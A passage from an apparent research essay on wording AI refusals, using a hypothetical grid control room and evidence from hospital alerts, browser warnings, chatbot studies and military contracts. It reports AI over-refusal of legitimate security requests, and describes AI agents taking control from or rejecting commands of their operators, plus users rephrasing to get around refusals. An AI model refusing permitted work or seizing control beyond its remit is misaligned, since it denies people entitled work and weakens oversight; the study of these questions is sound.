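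A company that wants fewer overrides would like wording to be the cause, because wording is easy to change. The best evidence on what causes overrides comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has long shown alerts about clinicians' orders and recorded what the clinicians did next. Most of these alerts are warnings that a clinician can dismiss, but some block the order, much as an AI's refusal does.

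### Two trials with the same blood thinner

Patients who take the anti-clotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two ways of handling orders for the combination. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, one group got a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. For the other group, a pharmacist intervened as usual.

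The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the control group.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving patients in the control group would be unethical.

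If clinicians with the block had reordered as often as the control group, they would have placed about 85 more orders, so there was one delay for roughly every 21 orders the block prevented. The researchers also counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed, so their measure can't separate good outcomes from bad ones. By the same measure, an operator who has a valid release code on a notepad but gives up on Line B would count as a success.

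The same university ran a companion trial during some of the same months. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders for warfarin with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The control group saw a commercial alert that needed no response, while the other group saw a customised alert that required one. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Veeva, the customised alert asked prescribers for a "reason for override".

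| | Nearly hard stop | Customised alert |
|---|---|---|
| Drug ordered with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | NSAID painkillers |
| What the clinician had to do to proceed | Certify the need by an inconvenient method | Respond and give a reason |
| Control group | Pharmacist's intervention | Alert that needed no response |
| Drug not reordered, new system | 57.2% (111 of 194 alerts) | 25% (114 of 464) |
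| Drug not reordered, control group | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |

The block changed what clinicians did, while the customised alert had no detectable effect. This suggests that the strength of the block matters more than the message, but the comparison is rough because the trials involved different drugs and control groups. Strom and colleagues also introduced the new alert and the compulsory response together, so annoyance at the extra step could have cancelled any benefit from better wording. Their result is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a 31% fall in the odds of inappropriate ordering to more than a doubling.

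### What people do when the block is firm

A Yale team reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in medical software. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, both worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other. None of the studies compared how often patients were harmed under each kind of stop.

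Firm blocks also produced workarounds. Of the ten studies that reported on users' experiences, three found poor acceptance:

- One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Recording did not increase, and users said they avoided the note template.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that would trigger the block.
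- A compulsory pain assessment led many doctors to click through by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory records.

In all three cases, clinicians found another way to continue their work, and the records became less reliable. The same could happen to the permit system. If the agent accepts an urgent order only after a crew release is entered, some operators may enter the release before the crew leader has called. The agent would then base its next refusal or agreement on a false record.

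*Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) explains workarounds as a way of coping with a mismatch between the workflow designers built and the one users prefer. Rewording a message does not remove that mismatch. The Yale team found better acceptance where hospitals had involved users, revised the design several times and responded quickly to complaints, and one study attributed this to the rarity of its hard stops. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the US medication safety organisation ISMP, similarly recommends that physicians and pharmacists help make decisions about hard stops.

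The hospital's hard stop blocked the order itself, but an AI agent may control only one of several routes to the switch. If the other terminal still works, the agent's refusal stops only people who ask the agent. To protect the crew, the network company has to lock the switch on every route while the permit is open, however the agent words its refusal.

### When most warnings are wrong

*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found that clinicians override 49% to 100% of alerts in routine practice. Researchers suspect the main cause is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because there are too many or because too few are relevant.

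False alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could have prevented harm, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, explains this as a shift from deliberate thinking to quick rules of thumb. It cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more, than those who received fewer than 10. Part of that evidence was self-reported, and busier shifts may have affected the nurses in other ways.

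Too many alerts and too many wrong alerts usually occur together, but two studies in the *Modulators* review help separate them. One hospital suppressed all drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The other used the patient's recent potassium level to decide how serious each alert was, and filtered out the less serious ones.

| Change | Alerts before | Alerts after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
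|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed alerts of intermediate severity | 19,217 | 4,461 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Used the patient's potassium level to filter alerts | 1,461 | 89 | 24.4% | 87.6% |

One hospital removed more than three-quarters of its alerts, and clinicians still overrode 96% of the rest. Another removed 94%, but chose which ones to remove by checking whether the danger was real for that patient. The hospitals used different software, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that reducing the number of alerts does little good unless the remaining ones warn of real dangers to the patient.

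In the second result, clinicians accepted a higher percentage of alerts after the change, but the number they accepted fell from about 356 to about 78. If some of the 278 lost acceptances would have prevented harm, the higher percentage doesn't reflect that loss. A network company that tunes its agent to refuse less often would have to check the refusals it eliminated as well as how often people accept the ones that remain.

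Overriding can be a reasonable response to a system that is often wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a refusal is right, *H* the harm from overriding a right refusal and *C* the cost of obeying a wrong one. Overriding has the lower expected cost if

p × H < (1 − p) × C

If five of the last six refusals were wrong, the operator might put *p* at one in six. Overriding then makes sense whenever *H* is less than five times *C*. That could be true of a refusal that protects equipment from slight wear, but not of Line B, where *H* is a death and *C* is a power cut. There, the operator should check with the crew even if the agent is usually wrong. An operator who has safely overridden five refusals may stop making this distinction.

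A stated reason can help by changing *p* for the case in hand, since the operator can check it against the notepad, but only if they read it. The *Modulators* review cites one study in which users closed most alerts in less than 3 seconds, and another in which emergency physicians took about 7 seconds on average. At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 3 seconds is enough for seven words, so the refusal would end at "Not done. Line B still off: no". Most people read faster than that, but someone who expects a false alarm may not read at all. Nahar and colleagues also found that explanations improve satisfaction much less when refusals are frequent.

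Repeating a refusal does not reliably make people accept it. In one study in the review, clinicians were somewhat more likely to accept a repeated alert (odds ratio 1.30), but in another they were far less likely to accept an alert repeated for the same drug and patient (odds ratio 0.03).

Adding facts about the case does not always increase acceptance either. In a randomised trial in the same review, clinicians accepted fewer drug interaction alerts when the message showed a low potassium level. If the feared side effect was too much potassium, a low level was a good reason to override. Likewise, a refusal that mentions the missing release should lead to more overrides when the operator really has the release, and the company should want those overrides.

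Alerts may still be useful even when clinicians often override them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Among randomised trials of alerts that interrupted the clinician, 8 of 12 found a benefit. All four studies of drug-allergy alerts found an improvement, but only 5 of 10 studies of drug-interaction alerts did. Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, so the overall success rate may be too high.

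### Changing the text or changing the layout

Browser security warnings are a cleaner test of wording. When a browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, it shows a full-page warning, and the user can turn back or continue to the site. For *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote and redesigned this page for Google Chrome, then tested it in surveys and with real users.

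The new warning text was meant to explain the threat in plain language, but most people still did not understand it well. Even so, the share who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Felt and colleagues attribute this increase to the layout, which made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to continue behind a less conspicuous link. They call this approach opinionated design.

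The *Modulators* review includes similar evidence from a study of 50,788 drug-interaction alerts. The odds of acceptance were 4.75 times as high for alerts with a better display, judged by features such as colour and shape. The study only looked at past alerts, and the systems with better displays may also have been better in other ways.

The browser result is useful for the control room but slightly worrying. A designer could make "Call crew leader" a large button and put the override in a menu, and more operators would probably make the call. But if they followed the layout without understanding the reason, they would follow it just as readily when the agent was wrong. A browser maker can accept that because turning back from a safe website does little harm, but an operator who turns back from a safe order loses Line A.

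### The urge to regain a freedom

A firm refusal could also provoke resistance. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of psychological reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. The theory predicts more resistance when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more forceful. "You must not switch Line B" should therefore provoke more resistance than "no crew release on record", even though both leave the line off.

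Reactance is related to negative face, the claim to act freely, but it predicts a stronger effect. A threat to face may make a refusal unpleasant, whereas reactance should make the operator want to turn Line B on more than before, or look for another way to do it, because the agent objected.

Clinicians reordered the drug much less often under the nearly hard stop than after a pharmacist's intervention, even though the stop restricted them more severely. If reactance were the main cause of overrides, the stop should have had the opposite effect. The trial didn't record how clinicians felt, so some may have been furious and given up only because the certification was so tedious. The chemotherapy template fits reactance better, because users avoided the whole template after one part became compulsory, but they might have done the same just to avoid a nuisance.

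Direct tests of reactance to refusals by AI systems or robots are hard to find. In most experiments on refusal wording, participants rated a message and had nothing to override. Their ratings may not predict behaviour, since someone might rate a refusal as courteous and still ignore it. To show reactance, an experiment would have to give people the same information in more and less controlling language, measure their anger and then observe whether they tried to regain the blocked option. Reactance is a good reason to avoid commands and moralising, but until such an experiment is done, it is a weak basis for predicting how many overrides that would prevent.

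### What chatbot users do after a refusal

The largest dataset on reactions to AI refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two language models a question and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds, including safety and legality, from "technical" refusals, where the model lacked the ability or information it needed.

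| Reply | Comparisons won | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The gap remained after Pasch controlled for the model, the length of the reply and the reply's similarity to the question. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

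Users mind a refusal less when it claims inability, but the agent can switch Line B, so the claim would be false. Saying "No crew release on record" is more honest and keeps some of the same advantage, because it cites missing information instead of judging the request.

Pasch also found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often. Users may have preferred explanations or just rewarded length, since longer replies of all kinds won about 8 points more often. Extra length made no clear difference for technical refusals. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the question did slightly better, by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 for technical ones. This mildly supports naming Line B and the permit, but both effects are tiny compared with the penalty for refusing at all.

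Ethical refusals did better when the reason for refusing was obvious. They won 11% of comparisons when an automated content checker had flagged the request as potentially harmful, and 7% when it had not. About 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds had not been flagged. These included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of the users who made them may have thought the refusal was wrong, much like a clinician who receives an irrelevant alert.

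None of this shows what people did next. Pasch left out about 7,500 conversations with more than one exchange, partly because follow-up messages could include attempts to refine the request or get around the refusal. Preferring one reply to another is also a much weaker reaction than overriding a refusal. A user who rejects one reply in a comparison loses nothing, because the other model's answer is already on the screen.

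That arrangement resembles switching to a different model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same website, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose. They found that companies' proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often than open-source ones, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky requests. The result comes from a statistical model of people's preferences, not from tracking users who switched services. Still, it suggests that a refusal can send people to a less capable system that refuses less. For the operator, that could be an older switching program that never checks permits.

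Rephrasing is harder to interpret than switching. An operator who repeats the order and adds "release code on my notepad" is correcting the agent, and the agent should check the code. An operator who describes the same switching operation as something else, hoping the agent will miss the permit, is working around it. If the log counts both as "rephrased", the company can learn very little from it about whether its refusals are working. The log should record whether the operator's second message contained new information that turned out to be true.

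### Buyers who want fewer refusals

Organisations can also try to avoid refusals by buying a system that refuses less often. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes contracts that the US Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes intended for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle, a journalist at The Intercept, obtained the documents through a freedom of information lawsuit.

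An expanded version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon contains a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that both sides signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to the expanded version. OpenAI says it rejected the clause, which came from an earlier draft and is not in the signed contract. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the phrase.

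The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The documents therefore show that the department wanted fewer refusals, but they do not establish what OpenAI promised.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on how often models refuse military questions. It tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations.

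| Developer | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Next 80B | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 7 |
| Meta | LLaMA 3 8B | 6 |
| Meta | LLaMA 4 17B | 2 |
| Various | The other 15 models | 0 |

The models refused 33 times in nearly 11,000 answers, or 0.3%, and no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Johns and colleagues argue that even a few refusals can matter, because they tend to concern serious subjects, such as when a unit may fire or how it should treat detainees, and leave the person to proceed without help. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some models' safety training.

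These counts are a poor guide to refusals in the field. The researchers had removed violent content from the questions, so a real order might produce more refusals. They also counted any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so the counts may include badly formatted replies. The models only had to choose the correct rule, not carry out an action. Every question also had a lawful answer, so a refusal was always a failure.

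The contract clause and the benchmark both concern how often models refuse, not how they word their refusals. But a buyer who looks only at the refusal rate could make the wording worse. Suppose a network company tests three agents with 1,000 switching orders, 20 of which would endanger a crew. The first agent openly refuses all 20, along with 10 safe orders. The second carries out all 1,000. The third gives vague guidance on the same 30 orders the first refused, without saying that it is refusing.

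The first agent has a refusal rate of 3% and the others 0%, even though the second could kill someone and the third leaves the operator waiting for a line that will stay off. The company should instead count how many safe orders each agent refused, how many dangerous ones it carried out and how often it failed to say that it had not acted. Reducing mistaken refusals would also address a likely cause of overrides, unlike demanding fewer refusals of every kind.

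### An experiment that would isolate wording

Hospitals seldom change only the wording of an alert. Of the 75 factors in the *Modulators* review, researchers had tested only 12 by changing something and measuring the result. One of those projects changed the display, the severity levels, the use of patient data and other features at the same time. Clinicians became about four times as likely to accept an alert when prescribing, but it is unclear which change was responsible.

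To isolate wording in the control room, researchers would need a simulator in which the agent refuses the same orders for everyone, at the same moment and with the same screen layout. Only the last words of the message would differ:

- "Not done. Line B still off: no crew release on record."
- "Not done. Line B still off: switching under permit is prohibited."
- "Not done. Line B still off: you should have checked first."

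Each has 11 words, so length could not explain a difference. A second terminal would be available, and the researchers would record who used it.

Researchers would also have to vary the other possible causes of overrides and workarounds. Half of the operators could work with an agent that is wrong in 10% of its refusals, and half with one that is wrong in 50%. Within each half, the second terminal would be locked for half of the operators and open for the rest. With three wordings, this makes 12 groups. Researchers could then see whether wording matters only when the agent is usually right, or only when the second terminal is open.

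Some wrong refusals should come with evidence that the operator can find, such as a release code on a notepad. The researchers could then score each wording by the share of wrong refusals that operators correct, minus the share of right refusals that they bypass. Suppose that with one wording, operators correct 60% of wrong refusals and bypass 10% of right ones, for a score of 50 points. With another, they correct 20% and bypass 5%, for a score of 15. The second wording is worse, even though it leads to fewer overrides.

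The experiment would need a lot of operators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overrides from 50% to 40%, researchers need about 385 refusals for each wording, assuming every refusal is independent. But each operator would receive ten refusals, and one person's decisions are related. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises to about 1,080 refusals, or 108 operators, for each wording. Comparing all 12 groups would take even more. Few companies employ that many operators. Showing every operator all three wordings would reduce the number needed, but operators might notice the wording changing and guess what the study was about.

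## Whether a refusal should say who can overrule it

The first sample refusal for Line B ended with "Crew leader: radio channel 4". Those words take 2 seconds to say, and the operator learns from them who can overrule the refusal.

The argument for saying who can overrule a refusal is that an operator who sees no approved way to get a human decision will look for an unapproved one, such as using another terminal. The argument against is that people tend to use any workaround a system advertises, so operators may come to treat refusals as a formality if every one explains how to get past it.

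### What people do when a route is missing or easy

Hospitals provide evidence for both arguments. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers to learn how they coped with computer security. They found emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door, because nobody wanted to keep out a clinician who had forgotten it. One records system required clinicians to order a blood thinner before ending a session, even for patients already taking one. The clinicians ordered a second dose, which could have been lethal, then logged in again to cancel it.

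Koppel and colleagues conclude that such workarounds are the norm. But most of their examples concern rules that were badly designed or slow to satisfy, so the examples cannot show how many workarounds a clearly stated route would have prevented.

Some hospitals gave staff an approved way past the controls, and staff overused it. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that let staff open patient records outside their normal permissions. Staff used this access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on drug cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent use of an override that skips the pharmacist's check. Browser makers have had some success with hiding the option to bypass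 a warning. Felt and colleagues report that adding steps before the "proceed" option improves adherence to warnings by 2% to 15%. However, according to SecurityWeek, the researchers were concerned that some users might not notice the button that reveals the option.

In all three cases, users could give themselves permission, whereas an operator who calls channel 4 has to ask the crew leader, who can say no. The evidence of overuse is therefore a good reason not to put a "Proceed anyway" button beside a refusal, but a weak reason to hide the crew leader's radio channel. The main drawback of naming the crew leader is that they may have to answer unnecessary calls while up a tower.

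### Which refusals a user may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a general rule for deciding which refusals a user may overrule. They describe a life cycle in which a machine checks whether a command is feasible, safe, consistent with norms and efficient. The machine may discover that a command isn't feasible only by trying it and failing, perhaps without identifying the cause. The other three checks require an analysis that produces reasons. If the machine refuses, it gives those reasons, and the user can contest them, which makes the machine reconsider the command.

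The machine has a duty to justify its refusal. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, it must show why it made this decision and why no other was possible. The table lists what they require for each ground.

| Ground for refusing | What the machine must provide | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | An account of what it tried and what happened | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A safety analysis | Yes |
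| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | A safety analysis | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | A safety analysis | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | The norm and the reasons it exists | Yes |
| Inefficient | Its competing responsibilities | In an emergency |

A user who wants to overrule the machine must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. That is enough for refusals based on safety or efficiency. If the refusal is based on a norm, the user must also contest that norm in a structured dialogue with the machine.

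The proposal is a sketch that no one has tested on users, and parts of it would not fit into 120 seconds. No operator can read a safety analysis in that time, so the message can include only its key finding, such as "no crew release on record". A structured dialogue of three exchanges, with 10 seconds for each side, would take a minute, so a refusal that only a dialogue can lift is close to final in an emergency.

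### Danger to the crew and danger to the operator

Re-energising Line B endangers the crew, so according to the table, the operator may not overrule the refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues reason that nearby workers, unlike the operator, cannot consent to the risk or override it. The operator's seniority and any offer to accept liability therefore make no difference.

Even so, the refusal isn't final. If the crew leader releases the permit, the reason for refusing disappears, and nobody has to overrule the refusal. The table covers only what the user may do, so a designer who copied its "No" into the message would leave out the crew leader, the one person who can help.

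Now suppose that the operator wants to go into a relay room to work a switch by hand. A low-oxygen alarm is sounding there, and the agent declines to unlock the door. Only the operator is at risk, so the table lets them overrule the refusal. The message could be:

> Door still locked: low-oxygen alarm. To enter, say "unlock at my risk".

This takes 4.8 seconds to say. It names the danger before the override, so an operator who did not know about the alarm can reconsider. The case for allowing the override is that the operator may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the alarm is faulty. Slavkovik and colleagues give a similar example, in which a surgeon considers a risky approach necessary but a medical robot does not.

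But few dangers affect only one person. If the operator collapses, a colleague may go in after them, and nobody will be at the desk when Line A trips. The network company should therefore decide beforehand which dangers affect only the operator, because someone watching a countdown will find that hard to judge.

### Accepting liability for an illegal order

The most doubtful entry in the table lets users overrule a refusal that was made because the request is illegal. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to make one break a norm if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. One of their examples is a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to get to a hospital faster, which is hard to object to if the street is empty.

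The argument works less well for Line B. The order is both unsafe for the crew and illegal, and the agent would normally refuse it on safety grounds because the life cycle checks safety first. But if the operator is sure that the crew has gone home and only the formal release is missing, the order looks safe but illegal, and the table would let the operator go ahead. The release is how the control room finds out that the line is safe, so an operator who is wrong about the crew would reason the same way.

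The operator also cannot take on all the liability. OSHA's regulation requires the employer to ensure that nobody starts re-energising a line until every crew has released its permit and all workers are clear. An operator who says "I accept responsibility" does not relieve the company of that duty or protect the crew.

The table has the same problem with ethical refusals. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so would be wrong. According to the table, the user could accept liability and have the emails sent, but the recipients cannot consent, just as the workers near an industrial robot cannot.

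A narrower rule would fit the paper's reasoning better. Users could overrule a legal or ethical refusal only if any harm would fall on themselves, or if the law or the company gives them the power to make an exception. For example, a shift manager might be able to waive a company rule requiring switching notices to be filed in advance, but not the permit on Line B.

### Refusals that should stand

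Guide dogs are a model for refusals that the person giving the order cannot overrule. A guide dog will not cross a road when a car is coming, even if its blind handler tells it to. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates need the same ability.

Mirsky describes five steps. The agent keeps a standing goal (protect repair crews), interprets the immediate instruction (turn on Line B), infers the plan behind it (relieve Line A) and checks whether the plan conflicts with the standing goal. If it does, the agent mediates by suggesting another plan (the Eastfield cut), asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command.

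What counts as disobedience depends on how much autonomy the agent has. The table applies Mirsky's six levels to the control room, with invented examples.

| Level of autonomy | Form of disobedience | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | None, although a fault may look like it | A switch jams |
| 1: Support | Corrects the user without being asked, but the user decides | The agent points out the permit, then obeys |
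| 2: Occasional | Ignores an unsafe instruction | The agent leaves Line B off |
| 3: Limited | Takes control from the user for a while | The agent cuts demand at Eastfield without approval |
| 4: Full, within constraints | Breaks one of its constraints | The agent cuts more demand than the company allows |
| 5: Full | Rejects its mission | The agent stops managing the network |

Leaving Line B off requires only level 2, the same level as the guide dog at the kerb. A company can therefore let the agent's refusal stand without letting the agent take over the network.

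Mirsky also holds that human designers should keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which a system acts on its own. So even a refusal that the operator cannot overrule may carry out a human decision, which the company made earlier and with more time to think.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a refusal always stands. In this mathematical model, a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one if harmed. The follower gains a point for each harmful action it blocks and loses one for blocking a harmless action. If a safe path to the goal exists, the best strategies reach the goal. But the players can be in a "safety trap", where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action keeps them in the trap. The follower can keep blocking harmful proposals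 and gaining points forever, while the leader never reaches the goal.

Line A is not in a true safety trap as long as the Eastfield cut is available. But an operator who doesn't realise that the refusal is final might repeat the order every 10 seconds. The agent would then correctly refuse 12 times before Line A trips, and the operator would have achieved nothing. The follower in the model can only obey or disobey, so the leader never learns whether to stop asking. A control-room agent can avoid this by telling the operator in its refusal whether to stop asking.

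### Three kinds of refusal

The message should therefore depend on what, if anything, would change the answer.

| What would lift the refusal | Situation | Message | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact | The crew has released the permit, but the release isn't on record | "Not done. Line B stays off until you enter the crew's release code." | 5.2 |
| A named person | The crew leader has not released the permit | "Not done. Line B stays off unless the crew leader, on channel 4, releases it." | 6.0 |
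| Nobody in the conversation | The crew leader has just reported that people are on the tower | "Not done. Line B stays off, whoever asks: the crew leader reports people on the tower." | 6.4 |

The agent often cannot distinguish the first two situations, because in both it sees only that a release is missing. It can cover both in 6.8 seconds:

> Not done. Line B stays off: no crew release on record. Enter code, or call channel 4.

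The third message leaves the operator nothing to do about Line B, so the agent should follow it immediately with "Approve Eastfield cut?" Even this refusal is final only for the current emergency, since the crew leader can release the permit once the crew has come down.

A refusal that names who can overrule it should also state when they can do so. The review of drug cabinets links high override rates partly to confusion about which overrides were permissible. An operator who reads "Shift manager can approve" may call about anything, but adding "if hospital supply is at risk" helps them judge whether the call is worth making.

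### Checking authority in seconds

If only certain people can lift a refusal, the agent needs a quick way to recognise them. The robot that Briggs and Scheutz programmed recognised them by role. When someone without the required role told it to disable its obstacle detection, it replied, "You are not authorized to do that" (World Economic Forum, 2015). The person learned that they lacked the required role, but not who had it.

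A login is weak proof of someone's role. In a survey reported by Ben-Gurion University, 73% of 299 medical staff and students said they had used a colleague's password to open medical records. A control-room agent that accepted any order from the shift manager's account might be obeying someone other than the manager.

For Line B, the permit system could give the crew leader a one-time code when it issues the permit. To release the permit, the crew leader would read the code over the radio and the operator would type it in. With 6.8 seconds for the message, 60 for the call and 5 for typing, this would take about 72 seconds. If the crew leader says no, there is still time for the 30-second cut at Eastfield. The code proves only that the release came from the person who holds it, so the crew leader still has to make sure that every worker is clear.

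The agent also has to name the right person. Under OSHA's rules, responsibility for a permit can pass to someone else, for example if the crew leader falls ill, so the message should take the name from the current record. If two crews hold separate permits on the line, both have to release them, so the message should name both crew leaders.

Some systems check authority afterwards instead. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes "break-the-glass" access, which lets a clinician override normal controls in an emergency. The clinician has to give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later. In a nonrandomised trial, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* found that an email after a first unauthorised access to patient data was 95% effective at preventing another. Checking afterwards would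 suit a late switching notice, but not an action that could electrocute a crew.

Naming a person is useless if nobody can reach them in time. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's limits on autonomous weapons would stop its models from helping if missiles were heading for the US. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar account from a defense official, but places the exchange in January. Anthropic called the claim "patently false" and said that all its proposed contract wording allowed missile defense.

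Michael has since described a scenario with only 90 seconds to respond, according to SecurityWeek. Whatever Amodei said, calling a supplier is a poor safeguard in an emergency that short. Permission written into a contract, as Anthropic says it offered, would make the call unnecessary. A network company should likewise settle in advance anything its agent would otherwise have to refer to someone who may not answer.

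### Saying how dangerous and how final it is

A designer who worries that operators will appeal every refusal should still not have the agent exaggerate the danger. "You will kill the crew" would probably discourage more people than "no crew release on record", but the agent doesn't know that anyone is on the line. If the crew has gone home, the operator will learn that the agent exaggerates, and may discount its next warning when people are on the tower.

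Exaggeration could also stop an operator from correcting a mistake, because people sometimes give up on an order even when persisting would work. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which people told a robot to knock down a tower of cans, and it protested. The robot would have obeyed after three repeated requests, but a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then. An operator with a valid release code might also give up if the agent made an open question sound settled. The robot's hidden rule would be a bad one for a control room, because it rewards people for insisting rather than for having new information.

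The opposite fault is to make a final refusal sound negotiable. "I'd need your supervisor's approval for that" is polite and gives the operator something to do, but the supervisor can't release the permit. A 60-second call would use half the available time and end in the same refusal. "I can't do that right now" is little better, because it suggests waiting, and Line A will trip while the operator waits.

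## Whether findings from unhurried users hold under time pressure

Most people in the experiments on refusals had time to think. The median participant in Nahar and colleagues' study took 16 minutes and 35 seconds to rate 18 replies and fill in several questionnaires, and misreading a reply had no consequences. Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants read about dangerous orders that someone else had given. The pilots and clinicians in the operational research were often under time pressure, but they were responding to alerts or to each other, not to an AI that had refused an instruction.

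### Recent studies that come close

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people a deadline, varied the wording of an AI's refusal and recorded what they did next. The closest is a firefighting game in *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight people searched a burning building with a robot teammate, whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. For 30 seconds midway through the game, the robot declined to come because it was helping someone else get out, which the player could not see. It told half of the players "I'm busy." It told the others that it could not come right now because it had to help someone evacuate first.

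The players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Point in the game | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the reason helped only later, as the robot went back to cooperating. An operator has to decide what to do about Line B in the first few seconds, before a reason is likely to have restored any trust. The reason is still useful then because it gives the operator information about the crew, but any gain in trust would mostly help with the next refusal.

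The evidence is thin, with only 19 people in each group. On a longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, the two groups' scores fell by nearly the same amount (6.4 and 5.8 points). The longer message also implied that the robot would come later, which may have reassured people as much as the reason did. The game had no explicit deadline. Players also could not overrule the robot, so the results cannot show whether lower trust leads to overrides.

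Two studies from 2026 included urgent requests but did not measure how people react to a refusal. In one task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a surgeon orders an electric shock for a patient who still has a guide wire in a vein. Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all refuse. The refusals are encouraging, but the task does not show whether a surgeon would understand them in time.

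*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students wrote while defending computer systems against live attackers in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three older models refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these mentions from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. An operator who answers a refusal with "I'm authorised to do this" might therefore waste several seconds on a second refusal. A message that asks for the crew's release code gives them something better to reply with.

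### Whether people under pressure rely more on the machine

Researchers know more about how people use automated advice when they are busy or hurried, but the results are mixed.

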